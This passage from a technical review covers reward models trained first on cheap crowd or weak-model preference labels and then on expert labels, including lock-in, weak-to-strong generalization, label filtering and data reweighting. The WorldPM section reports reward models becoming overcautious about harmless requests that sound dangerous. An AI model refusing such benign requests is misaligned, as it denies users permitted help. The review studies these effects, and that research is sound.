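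The tests fall into four types. Objective tests have a correct answer, as in mathematics or programming. Adversarial tests pair a sound response with a polished but flawed one. Subjective tests are scored against the preferences of people or an AI judge, and safety tests concern harmful requests. Averaging the largest model's published scores, which the team adjusted for length and formatting, gives the following changes from adding the web votes.

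| Type of test | 7,000 later pairs | 100,000 later pairs | 800,000 later pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | +5.2 points | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Adversarial | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Subjective | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Safety | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

As in the Anthropic experiment, the gain is largest when later labels are scarce. The datasets also differ in source and quality, so size may not be the only reason for the trend. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.6, 2.1 and 1.6 points on the objective tests. Its benefit from a small second stage was half as large but faded more slowly.

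The model lost some of what it had learned from the web votes during the second stage. On an adversarial test that inserts factual errors into chat responses, it chose the correct response about 90% of the time after training on the web votes alone. After fine-tuning on the 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, the largest model scored 82.2%, only slightly above the 81.0% of the model trained without the votes. With UltraFeedback, it scored 79.5%, compared with 80.2% without the votes. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning easily disrupts simple features.

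A few thousand later labels nearly erased a useful skill, which counts against lock-in, the idea that early training permanently fixes a model's judgments. Errors may not disappear as easily, though, because later labels correct only the errors they contradict. If the second-stage annotators also like long answers, or if the second dataset has few pairs in which the longer answer is worse, the second stage won't correct a preference for length.

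WorldPM also contains the best evidence on how such a preference develops. The team split held-out Stack Exchange pairs by whether the longer or the shorter answer had won. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won and on only 57% of the others. The first figure stayed roughly constant, while the second rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. The model quickly learned that longer answers usually win, then learned the exceptions gradually over most of the run.

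So an early error can fade if later labels contradict it often enough. But the growth is logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size takes twice as many pairs as the last. A few hundred expert labels could hardly have the effect that millions of votes had here, unless the developer chose pairs in which the longer response is worse.

Training on the web votes first even reduced a bias that remained in models trained only on HelpSteer2, the smaller and more carefully labeled dataset. On the test with inserted factual errors, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on HelpSteer2 had a raw score of 51.9%, barely better than guessing. Adding the web votes first raised this to 65.1%. After the adjustment for length and formatting, the same models scored 78.3% and 82.2%. Across the three adversarial tests, the average gain was 14.7 points before the adjustment and 4.8 after it, so roughly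 two thirds of the improvement came from relying less on style.

Pretraining the reward model on web votes also helped when the team used it to train a language model. The language model scored 64.5 on their internal programming test, compared with 56.6 when trained with a reward model that skipped this pretraining.

### Reversing the order

Neither Askell and colleagues nor the WorldPM team tried training on the web votes last. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) does use the reversed order, but with two kinds of label from the same annotation project. For the HelpSteer2 dataset, annotators at the data vendor Scale AI first rated each response separately, for example from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. They then said which of two responses was better and by how much, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better).

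Researchers at Nvidia trained a 70-billion-parameter model on each kind of label, ratings and preferences. For ratings, they penalized the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores. For preferences, the best version multiplied the usual loss by the stated strength of the preference, m, giving −m log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), so that a "much better" pair counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. They then continued training some of the models on the other kind of label.

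| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Preferences only | 92.7 |
| Ratings only | 93.0 |
| Ratings, then preferences | 93.7 |
| Ratings, then the same ratings converted to pairs | 92.9 |
| Preferences, then ratings | 92.2 |

The conversion run is a useful control because it repeated the same judgments in a new format and added nothing, so the gain from the preferences came from new information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

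The differences are small. RewardBench has 2,985 items, so chance alone gives each score an error of about half a point. The researchers also picked the best saved version of each model by its RewardBench score, which inflates all the results. When they removed 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with the test, the best score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. The gap of 1.5 points between the two orders is harder to attribute to chance, but the researchers suggest that a mismatch in scale could explain it. A model trained on preferences can give scores from about −35 to 5, since only the differences between scores matter. If it is then trained to predict ratings between 0 and 4, its initial errors are very large, and correcting them may destroy what it had learned.

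Switching loss functions can also stop learning altogether. The robotics paper *Residual Reward Models* (2025) trained a reward model on demonstrations using squared error, then fine-tuned it on preferences. When the loss changed at 400,000 steps, the gradient fell almost to zero and the model stopped improving. Learning a correction to add to the first reward gave far better results than fine-tuning.

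The later labels had almost no effect because the two training objectives were mismatched, and labels of any quality would have failed in the same way. A developer who didn't know the cause could mistake this for severe lock-in. Measuring the size of the gradient when the second stage begins is an easy way to check for the problem. Using the same format and the same loss for crowd and expert labels should mostly prevent it.

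### First stages without human votes

Some recent reward models replace the votes with other signals. *GRAM* (2025) trains a model on unlabeled data first and then adapts it to the task. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), the model learns to tell the outputs of different language models apart, and its accuracy improves predictably with scale. *WildReward* (2026) uses a more natural human signal, ordinary users' interactions.

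A first stage without votes can't teach the reward model the crowd's errors, but it can teach it other errors. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for image descriptions on pairs of captions. Each pair contained a caption from the web and an altered copy, for instance with the color of a fence changed, and the original always counted as better. The largest version matched or beat GPT-4o on three benchmarks. But a reward model trained instead on human captions paired with a model's captions of the same images scored 36% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Such captions differ in author, length and style as well as in accuracy, and the reward model learned those differences too.

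Askell and colleagues found that training on pairs of human and machine text transferred well, but they then fine-tuned on human judgments, whereas the captioning model had no second stage. That fine-tuning may have corrected the same kind of fault seen in the captioning model, but nobody has tested this directly.

The design of the captioning model also suggests a possible source of lock-in. Li and colleagues left the underlying language model unchanged and trained only a simple scoring layer on top. With a fixed penalty on the size of the weights, the training loss has a single minimum, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point. A second stage run to completion on new labels would therefore produce the same weights with or without the first stage. In a model of this type, lock-in can arise only if training stops early, as it does when a developer makes one pass over a few hundred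 expert labels. Most reward models also change their internal features during training, so even a completed second stage may not remove the effects of the first.

### Surviving errors and average scores

None of these second stages relied on domain experts, such as doctors judging medical answers. The summary judgments in the Anthropic experiment came from trained workers, and GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues call the HelpSteer2 labels "expert annotations" in *WorldPM*, but the labels came from trained annotators who followed detailed guidelines. These second stages therefore corrected general judgments of quality and rarely corrected the specialist mistakes that a developer would hire experts to find.

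The researchers also compared staged training with leaving out a stage, but they didn't compare it with training on all the same labels in one run. The gains therefore show that cheap labels are useful, but not that they should come first.

Average scores can also hide differences in the errors that reward models make. Li and colleagues divided their altered captions into two groups, according to whether a standard image-matching model could detect the change, and trained one reward model on each. The two had similar benchmark scores but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations, meaning claims about things that are not in the image. A third model was trained on 3,462 pairs that mostly contrasted a captioning system's own correct and incorrect outputs, as sorted by automatic checks. It scored 61.5% on one of the benchmarks, against 66.9% and 68.2% for the other two, so a developer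 choosing by average accuracy would have rejected it. Yet it was the only one of the three to select captions with fewer invented objects than the system's default output.

WorldPM offers one possible example of weak lock-in. As training on web votes continued, the models became overcautious about harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game. On a test of such requests, the largest model scored 97.1% when trained on the votes and then on 800,000 other pairs, compared with 98.4% when trained on those pairs alone. The difference is only a few test items, and it did not appear with the two smaller datasets. The 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the same 800,000 pairs, scored 3.2 points higher with the votes than without them.

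## Experiments with weak models standing in for cheap labelers

Many researchers avoid the cost of collecting expert judgments by using the existing labels in a public dataset instead. They replace the crowd labels with labels from a small language model. They then train a much larger model on the small model's labels and check how close its performance comes to that of an identical model trained on the dataset's labels. Because they need no new human labels, they can repeat the test across many models and tasks.

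### The design and how to score it

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this design at OpenAI to study how people might train AI systems more capable than themselves. It also fits a developer with cheap labels, because there too a capable model learns from unreliable judgments. The experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers split a dataset in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the correct labels of the first half. This model is the weak supervisor.
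2. The supervisor labels the second half. On most tasks its labels are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that response A is better.
3. The researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

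PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In one test on photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labeled 56.6% of the images correctly. The student, a classifier built on a newer vision model, reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore gained it 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over AlexNet, a PGR of 41.5%. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it is worse.

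The training loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the supervisor's, so with unlimited data the student should end up copying the supervisor, errors included, and its PGR should fall to zero. In practice, training is short, and the student starts with much relevant knowledge from pretraining. EleutherAI, an open-source research group that later repeated part of the study, compares this knowledge to a statistical prior. The labels are better evidence of how the supervisor labels than of the correct answers, but the student's prior favors the correct answers.

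### Good results on language tasks, poor ones on reward models

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language datasets converted to two-way choices, on chess puzzles, and on the human comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

The typical PGR on the language tasks was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. On the ChatGPT comparisons it was only about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%, even when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor.

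Burns and colleagues did not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the pretraining text probably contained questions much like those in the language datasets, so the student needed only a hint about what the task was. The preferences of ChatGPT's labelers may have depended more on instructions and tastes that the student had never seen. If so, the poor result on those preferences is more relevant to a developer whose experts apply specialist standards.

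The method that worked best on the language tasks trained the student partly on its own predictions. Burns and colleagues replaced the supervisor's label with a weighted average of that label and the student's current prediction, with the prediction rounded to yes or no. For example, if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the student's prediction rounds to "no", and the two have equal weight, the new training target is 0.35. This confidence loss raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student with the weakest supervisor. A different method worked best on the reward data.

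| Training of the student reward model | PGR |
|---|---|
| Weak labels only | about 10% |
| Weak labels, stopped at the best moment | about 5 points higher |
| Generative fine-tuning, then weak labels | 10 to 20 points higher |
| Generative fine-tuning and stopping at the best moment | 30% to 40% |

In generative fine-tuning, the student first learned to predict every response in the comparison data word by word, without seeing which ones people preferred. Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling model the same extra step, so the higher PGR isn't just due to a better starting point. But some of the responses came from people or stronger models, and learning to imitate them may have given the student extra information about quality. Askell and colleagues had also found that word prediction made a first stage of training on cheap labels more useful, although they trained on both objectives at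 once.

The researchers needed correct labels to stop at the best moment, because they picked the point in training at which the student scored highest on the test. They call this "cheating" and offer it only as a sign of what better stopping rules could achieve. A developer with a few hundred expert pairs could legitimately do something similar by setting them aside to decide when to stop training on the cheap labels, though the choice would be less precise with so few pairs.

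### How students pick up their supervisors' mistakes

Early stopping helped because students overfitted to the supervisor's errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the ChatGPT comparisons often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of a single pass through the data. The student was learning the pattern in the supervisor's mistakes, so it overfitted even though every example was new, whereas ordinary overfitting comes from seeing the same examples repeatedly.

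The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of items and the student agrees with it on 80%, the two must share an error on at least 10% of items. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them.

How much a student copies its supervisor's errors depends on the kind of error. In a small experiment with science questions, Burns and colleagues compared two sets of labels with the same accuracy. The first set came from a supervisor built from a subset of the student's own input features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly. That student ended up hardly better than the supervisor. They made the second set by flipping correct labels at random, and the student trained on it became much more accurate than the labels.

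When all the wrong labels in full language tasks were on the longest prompts, students learned this error much faster than they learned a small model's mistakes. In the most extreme test, every prompt included a sentence stating the supervisor's answer. The average PGR dropped from around 20% to 0.2%, and reached only about 5% even with the confidence loss.

These tests show that systematic errors do the most damage when the student can easily predict where they will occur. Errors caused by a crowd's preference for long or confident answers are easy to predict from the text, so they probably resemble the long-prompt errors more than random flips.

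EleutherAI's replication used public models, with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B, a student with about 16 times as many parameters. PGR was positive on all 21 language datasets where there was room to improve. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the average gain was small enough to be due to chance. This is consistent with OpenAI's result, which showed large gains mainly for much bigger students. The replication confirms the original study's encouraging results, but it did not test reward models, where the original results were discouraging.

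### Newer reward models, tested away from home

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) returned to reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using newer public systems. Llama-3.2-1B supervised Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-1.7B supervised Qwen3-8B. They used three datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained a supervisor and a student on one dataset, then tested the student on that dataset and on the other two in the same category.

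Besides their prompts, the datasets differ in response length and in how the responses were judged. Preferred responses average 389 tokens (word pieces) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Paid annotators compared the responses in HelpSteer3, while GPT-4 scored those in UltraFeedback.

On the datasets they were trained on, the Llama students had PGRs from 32% to 146%, far above the 10% that Burns and colleagues had reported. Averaged over both model pairs and all six datasets, students trained in the ordinary way scored only 1.0 percentage point below large models trained on the dataset's own labels. On the other datasets, they scored 6.4 points below large models trained directly on those datasets.

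Le and colleagues present this loss as a hidden weakness of weak supervision, but a breakdown in their appendix shows that most of it came from the change of dataset. Large models trained on the first dataset's correct labels fell 5.2 points short on the other datasets. Replacing those labels with a small model's widened the shortfall by another 1.15 points, about the same as the effect on the first dataset. A developer should therefore collect expert pairs on the kinds of prompt the reward model will be used on, and not rely on a test set drawn from the cheap data.

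The researchers' remedy, called ANCHOR, keeps the student's internal representations close to those it had before fine-tuning. They keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model, run each response through both versions, and add a penalty to the loss:

L = L(weak labels) + λD.

D is the average squared difference between the two versions' final-layer activations on the words of the response, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used λ = 0.0001, the weakest of the three values they tried. Weaker penalties did better in nearly every comparison, so the best value may be even lower. The penalty adds about 14% to training time but no time afterward, because the frozen copy is no longer needed.

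The models trained on HelpSteer3 include both a clear success and a clear failure. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly.

| Training on HelpSteer3 | Llama, tested on HelpSteer3 | Llama, tested on Anthropic Helpful | Qwen, tested on HelpSteer3 | Qwen, tested on Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, dataset's labels | 74.0 | 53.0 | 75.7 | 59.4 |
| Large model, small model's labels | 75.7 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 59.4 |
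| The same with anchoring | 77.6 | 61.2 | 76.1 | 56.8 |
| Large model, dataset's labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 79.2 | 58.4 |

The ordinary Llama student outperformed its supervisor on HelpSteer3 but was only slightly better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. With anchoring, it matched the large model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels. However, the researchers chose the penalty's strength on HelpSteer3 data, which may make this result look better than it is. For Qwen, anchoring helped on HelpSteer3 but lowered accuracy on Anthropic Helpful to below that of the small supervisor. No other penalty strength or choice of layer fixed this. Even when trained on HelpSteer3's own labels, the large Qwen model scored slightly below the small one, so training on HelpSteer3 seems to have transferred poorly to Anthropic Helpful in this case.

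Averaged over all the transfers, anchoring cut the extra loss from weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, but did little to reduce the 5.2 points lost from changing datasets. When reward models picked the best of four UltraFeedback responses, the anchored ones chose correctly 2.2 percentage points more often than the ordinary ones. The confidence loss, which was very effective on OpenAI's language tasks, brought almost no average benefit on other datasets and did slightly worse on the dataset the models were trained on.

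Simpler ways of limiting how far training changes the model, such as stopping early or penalizing changes to the weights, gave part of the benefit for Llama, and on UltraFeedback the weight penalty even beat anchoring. Early stopping did not help for Qwen.

Le and colleagues ran a further test that has some bearing on lock-in. They froze the Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 and used correct labels to train only a simple scoring layer on top. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 was 71.1% for the ordinary student and 75.2% for the anchored one. The way a model learns from weak labels can thus affect the accuracy that later training on correct labels can reach. They did not run the same test on a model that had never seen the weak labels, so the result can't show whether training on those labels did harm overall.

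### When PGR breaks down

One of the Qwen students in this study has a PGR of 1,537.5%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the supervisor scored 87.97%, the ceiling 88.05%, and a student trained with the confidence loss 89.20%. The calculation is

PGR = (89.20 − 87.97) / (88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23 / 0.08 = 15.375.

The student's gain of 1.23 points is modest. Its PGR is enormous because the ceiling model scored only 0.08 points above the supervisor, a difference of about one item in a test of 1,222. If the ceiling model had judged two fewer items correctly, the student's PGR would have been large and negative. At this accuracy, the margin of chance error on a single score is nearly a full point, so the test can't establish whether the ceiling model or the supervisor was better. The same student scored below its supervisor on Anthropic Harmless.

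For the Qwen pair, the gap between supervisor and ceiling was less than one point on four of the six datasets. On those four, the small model was about as good a judge as the large one, so it hardly counts as a weak labeler. PGR is informative only when the gap is several times larger than the error in measuring it, and studies should also report the three accuracies used to compute it.

### Choosing which weak labels to trust

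A developer can discard or replace the labels most likely to be wrong instead of changing how the student learns. The simplest filters use no labels known to be correct, and their results are mixed. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. EleutherAI removed the 10% of labels that conflicted most with predictions made from the student's internal activations, and students trained on the remaining labels did worse than students trained on all of them.

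Other filters learn from correct labels on a related task. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used science questions with known answers to train a 14-billion-parameter student to predict whether it could answer a question correctly. On a new dataset, the student used its own answer wherever it was at least 80% sure. Elsewhere it used the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor, this raised PGR from 45% to 71% on a second set of science questions, from 18% to 41% on yes-or-no reading questions, and from 21% to 45% on everyday reasoning.

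Between a third and three quarters of this gain came from the correct labels on the extra science questions alone. As a control, Lang and colleagues trained the student on the same questions but then used every weak label unchanged, and PGR was 64%, 33% and 30%. After training on science questions, the student did no better than chance at predicting which grade-school math problems it would get right.

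Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to estimate the probability that a supervisor's answer was correct from the supervisor's internal activations. The student then trained only on the answers with the highest estimates. In chess, filtering the answers of a supervisor that solved only 6.9% of puzzles produced a training set in which about 95% of the moves were correct.

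On general-knowledge questions, a 14-billion-parameter student reached 87.1% accuracy when trained on filtered labels, 86.0% on unfiltered labels and 87.0% on correct labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe such results as nearly lossless. Their measure of recovery starts from the untrained student's accuracy (79.4%), while PGR starts from the supervisor's (52.6%). By PGR, the untrained student would already have recovered 78% of the gap, and the student trained on unfiltered labels 97%, so recovery figures can't be compared between studies that use different measures.

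The gains from filtering were larger in chess, where the same student solved 44.1% of test puzzles with filtered labels, 38.1% with unfiltered labels and 39.9% with correct labels on randomly chosen puzzles. When the researchers replaced the few wrong moves in the filtered set with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, so the advantage over correct labels came mainly from which puzzles the filter selected. But in a different family of models, the largest student scored only 41.5% with filtered labels, compared with 54.5% with correct labels.

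This kind of filter needs correct labels to train on. In chess, a filter trained on 100 labeled puzzles scored a correct label above a wrong one 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate rose to 84% with 1,000 puzzles and 96% with 50,000. At the $32 a pair from *JudgmentBench*, 1,000 expert labels would cost $32,000 and 50,000 would cost $1.6 million. The filter also needs access to the labeler's internal activations, which a developer can get from an AI judge but not from a crowd worker. The researchers leave noisy human labels to future work.

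A filter based on agreement would also work with human labelers. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) trained a process reward model, which scores each step of an argument instead of the whole response. The arguments were about how switching off one gene affects another. Experts would have had to check every step of 351,000 chains of reasoning, so the researchers used automatic labels. A language model judged each step under three different prompts. Three smaller models also tried to complete the reasoning from that step, and the step counted as good if they usually reached the known answer. A majority vote decided the label.

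The researchers then sorted the steps by whether the labeling methods agreed on the step and whether they tended to agree on the 20 most similar steps. Training only on steps that met both criteria used about 62% of the labels, with almost no loss of accuracy. Adding steps on which the methods disagreed, but whose most similar steps they tended to agree on, improved results on a type of cell absent from training.

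They also selected 100,000 chains with a balanced mix of clear and disputed steps. A reward model trained on these chains scored about 64.5 on a combined measure of precision and recall for the new cell type, compared with 64.0 for one trained on all 351,000. When a different language model wrote the reasoning, the full set did slightly better, so selection mainly reduced the amount of training data needed.

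An error that all the labelers share doesn't show up as disagreement, and here all the labels came from models in one family, with a single judge producing half of the labels. Chan and colleagues had no expert labels for the steps, so nobody knows how often the methods agreed on a wrong verdict.

### How well a small model imitates a crowd

A small model makes mistakes mainly because it lacks ability, and those mistakes may be irregular and hard for a large model to copy. Crowd workers make mistakes for reasons that appear throughout human writing, such as trusting a confident tone, so a large model trained on that writing can probably predict their mistakes much better. Burns and colleagues warn that this difference may make their results too optimistic, and their tests with easily copied errors suggest that the effect could be large.

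In other ways, a small model is worse than a crowd. Different workers make some independent errors, while a single small model has the same biases on every pair. Crowd workers also know what ordinary readers find clear, which a small model can only approximate.

In the reward-model experiments, the supervisors also had help that a crowd lacks, because each first trained on correct labels from the same dataset. Le and colleagues used between 3,931 and 57,698 pairs for this, and a developer with that many expert pairs could train the large model on them directly. A supervisor that had never seen the experts' labels would be a closer match to a crowd. In most cases, the "correct" labels were also not expert judgments. The ChatGPT data recorded ordinary labelers' preferences, so a student that matched the ceiling there would also have learned those labelers' biases.

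Most of these experiments also stop before the expert stage, so they correspond to the run with cheap labels only. PGR measures how good a reward model can become before any expert labels are added, not how many of the remaining errors those labels would remove. Burns and colleagues briefly tried adding correct labels after weak ones, with encouraging results, but only on language tasks.

Burns and colleagues suggested replacing the small model with real people of limited knowledge, such as third-graders. Researchers could try a version of this with adults using MultiPref, in which crowd workers and experts judged the same pairs. They could measure the crowd's accuracy on pairs where the experts agree, train one reward model on the crowd's labels and another on the experts', and calculate PGR from the three scores. If the model trained on the crowd's labels did no better than the crowd, the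 success of large models in learning from small ones would be a poor guide to what large models can learn from people.

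## Theory of what a few expert labels can correct, and a test on reward models

Most of the experiments with weak models stop before adding any expert labels. In a simple enough model, researchers can analyze the expert stage mathematically, step by step, and see which errors it removes. The analysis also suggests using expert labels to choose among the cheap ones, and researchers have since tested this on reward models.

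### One expert example in a two-feature model

Suppose a reward model scores a response on two features, quality and length:

score = w₁ × quality + w₂ × length.

The right weights are 1 and 0, but the model has learned weights of 1 and 0.5 from cheap labels by people who like long answers. An expert then scores one response, and the developer trains the model until its score matches the expert's.

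Many pairs of weights would match. When training minimizes the squared error, each update changes the weights in proportion to the example's feature values, so a feature with a value of zero keeps its old weight. Training therefore ends at the smallest change that fits the example:

new weights = old weights + (expert's score − model's score) × x / |x|²,

where x stands for the two feature values and |x|² is the sum of their squares. The table compares the staged model with a fresh model whose weights both start at zero.

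| Expert example (quality, length) | Expert's score | Staged model's weights | Fresh model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Expert labels correct the model only in the directions they test. With the example (1, 0), the staged model already gives the right score, so the false weight on length stays. With (1, 1), its score of 1.5 is too high by 0.5, and training takes 0.25 off each weight because the example doesn't separate the two features. Only (0, 1), which tests length by itself, fixes the model.

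After the example (1, 0), the fresh model is exactly right, but only because it happened to start with the right weight on length. The staged model still gives length too much weight, which is strong lock-in. After either of the other examples, the staged model is better. The cheap labels and the number of expert labels are the same in all three cases, so lock-in here depends entirely on which example the expert judged.

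In a preference pair, the feature values are the differences in quality and length between the two responses. A pair in which the better response is also longer is (1, 1), and a pair of equally good responses with different lengths is (0, 1). A preference label gives no exact score to match, but each update still changes the weights along the difference between the responses. If the expert set has both a pair in which the better response is longer, (1, 1), and one in which it is shorter, (1, −1), each with a target of 1, only a weight of 1 on quality and 0 on length fits both, and the order of training no longer matters.

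A model with more features needs more expert examples. If the examples and the model's error point in random directions, 100 examples in a model with 1,000 features remove about 10% of the squared error on average. Real reward models have hundreds of millions of weights or more, but counting weights probably overstates the difficulty, because an error such as a preference for length may lie along a few directions that many pairs share.

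### Choosing among the cheap labels

The example (1, 1) can be more useful if the developer uses it to choose training data instead of training on it. Suppose half of the cheap labels come from careful raters, who judge only quality, and half from hasty raters, who count length as much as quality. A model trained on the careful half has weights of 1 for quality and 0 for length, so it gives the example a score of 1. A model trained on the hasty half has weights of 1 and 1, so it gives a score of 2. The expert's score is 1, so the developer can tell that the careful half is better. Retraining on that half gives exactly the right weights, whereas fine-tuning on the example gave 0.75 and 0.25.

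In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this result for linear regression with two main features and a very large number of weak, irrelevant ones. The correct label equals the first main feature. Half of the cheap labels are correct, and the other half are too high or too low by δ, depending on the sign of the second main feature. The second feature represents length, which should not affect the label.

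They compared two ways to use n′ expert labels:

- **Staged training** fits the model to all the cheap labels, or to a random subset, and then fine-tunes it on the expert labels until it matches them exactly.
- **Ideal selection** tries every subset of the cheap labels of a given size, fits a model to each, and keeps the one with the smallest error on the expert labels. It does no fine-tuning.

The cheap labels teach the staged model a false weight of δ/√(2π), or about 0.4δ, on the second feature. Fine-tuning then reduces the error but can't remove it. As the number of cheap labels grows, the expected squared error of the staged model stays at or above

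(δ² / 2π) × (λ / (λ + n′))²,

where λ is the combined variance of the irrelevant features and each main feature has a variance of 1. The error of ideal selection falls to zero with as few as four expert labels.

Fine-tuning does not completely remove the false weight because there are more features than expert labels. The model can match those labels by slightly adjusting thousands of irrelevant features instead. Selection never fits the expert labels directly. However many subsets it searches, the predictions in this setting depend on only two weights, and a few expert labels are enough to compare them.

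The first factor in the formula is the squared error before fine-tuning, and the second is the minimum share that remains afterward. That share depends on λ and the number of expert labels. With λ = 1, at least 4% of the squared error remains after four labels, but only 0.01% is guaranteed to remain after 100. With λ = 100, at least 25% remains after 100 labels. The theorem therefore proves lock-in for a fixed number of expert labels, and the effect fades as that number grows.

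Driss and colleagues didn't analyze pooled training, but their formulas imply that it would do worse than staged training here. As more cheap labels were added to the pool, the effect of a fixed number of expert labels would shrink to nothing, and the whole false weight would remain.

The assumptions favor selection. They include an ideal selector that no computer could run, since there are about 10²⁸ ways to choose 40 labels from just 100. They also make half of the cheap labels perfectly correct, with correctness unrelated to either main feature, so the good labels cover every kind of input. Real crowd errors often cluster on particular items. If nearly everyone misjudges confident but false medical answers, a selector will find few correct cheap labels on those answers.

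Two further theorems cover other kinds of cheap data. When the wrong labels are off by a huge amount, even one expert label lets the ideal selector reject all of them, provided that there are enough correct labels. This is less relevant to preference labels, which can't be arbitrarily far off because their only possible error is naming the wrong response.

In the last theorem, the cheap labels are all correct but cover a different mix of inputs from the experts' domain. Selecting some of them can still work better than staged training on all of them, if the selected inputs shift the model's remaining error onto a feature that barely varies in the experts' domain, so the error does little harm there. But in the same construction, selection does no better when the two domains have the same mix of inputs. A developer whose cheap labels are accurate and on the right topics may therefore gain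 nothing by discarding some of them.

*The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) also studies staged training with correct labels and different inputs, and its results are more favorable. For a large class of problems, about N² examples from the first domain are as useful as N from the target domain, and fine-tuning on a few target examples can greatly reduce the number needed from the first domain. The theorem from Driss and colleagues describes a harder case, in which the irrelevant features grow stronger as the cheap set grows, so a fixed number of expert labels changes almost nothing. Staged training is thus better supported when the cheap labels are right and only the prompts differ.

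### From selection to weights

Data weighting replaces the choice between keeping and discarding a label with a number. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, worked out what the ideal weights would be. Let q be the share of cheap labels that favor response A in some type of pair, and η the share of correct labels that would. Unweighted training leads to a score difference of log(q / (1 − q)). If labels for A have weight g(A) and labels for B have weight g(B), the difference becomes

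log(q / (1 − q)) + log(g(A) / g(B)).

The right weights make this equal to log(η / (1 − η)). For example, if 30% of cheap labels favor A but 80% of expert labels would, the labels for A need about 9.3 times the weight of those for B. Weighting can't help if no cheap label favors A.

Qu and colleagues proved that weights chosen to minimize the loss on clean pairs reach this ratio. The proof requires that the clean pairs cover every type of pair and that the weights can vary freely between types. It concerns a method that trains a language model directly on preference pairs, but the loss has the same form as a reward model's.

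Clean pairs are expensive, so in practice Qu and colleagues instead chose weights that keep the model's judgments stable when software translates the prompt into Chinese and back. This may expose random errors but not a bias toward longer responses, because a model that always prefers the longer response is perfectly stable.

Driss and colleagues kept the expert pairs and designed an algorithm that can run on real reward models:

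1. Give every cheap pair a weight of 1 and train the reward model, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight.
2. Measure the trained model's loss on the expert pairs.
3. For each cheap pair, calculate how a slightly larger weight would have changed the loss on the expert pairs. This quantity, the metagradient, is a derivative taken through the training process itself.
4. Raise the weights of pairs that would have reduced the loss, lower the others, but never below zero, and repeat.

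In the two-feature example, suppose the hasty raters' labels have a share p of the total weight. The model then scores the example (1, 1) at 1 + p, so its squared error is p². Lowering p always reduces the error, so the algorithm keeps lowering it until the hasty labels have no weight.

Taking a derivative through a full training run takes a lot of computation, so Driss and colleagues usually divided each run into ten or so segments and updated the weights after each one. They found that very short segments did much worse. This may explain why earlier attempts at weighting, some of which took the derivative through only one training step, had mixed results.

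They also tried computing each pair's weight from a numerical summary of the prompt and both responses, instead of storing a separate weight for each pair. The formula is simple, with 4,609 parameters. This version performed about as well and could assign weights to pairs collected later.

### The test on reward models

Driss and colleagues tested the algorithm with 155,577 votes from Arena as the cheap labels. For the expert labels, they used pairs in science, mathematics and programming, which they call STEM. Some of these came from paid annotators with a relevant degree or experience in software engineering, and the rest were mathematics pairs with verified answers. They used 6,796 STEM pairs to set the weights and another 6,796 for testing. The reward model was small, with 0.5 billion parameters.

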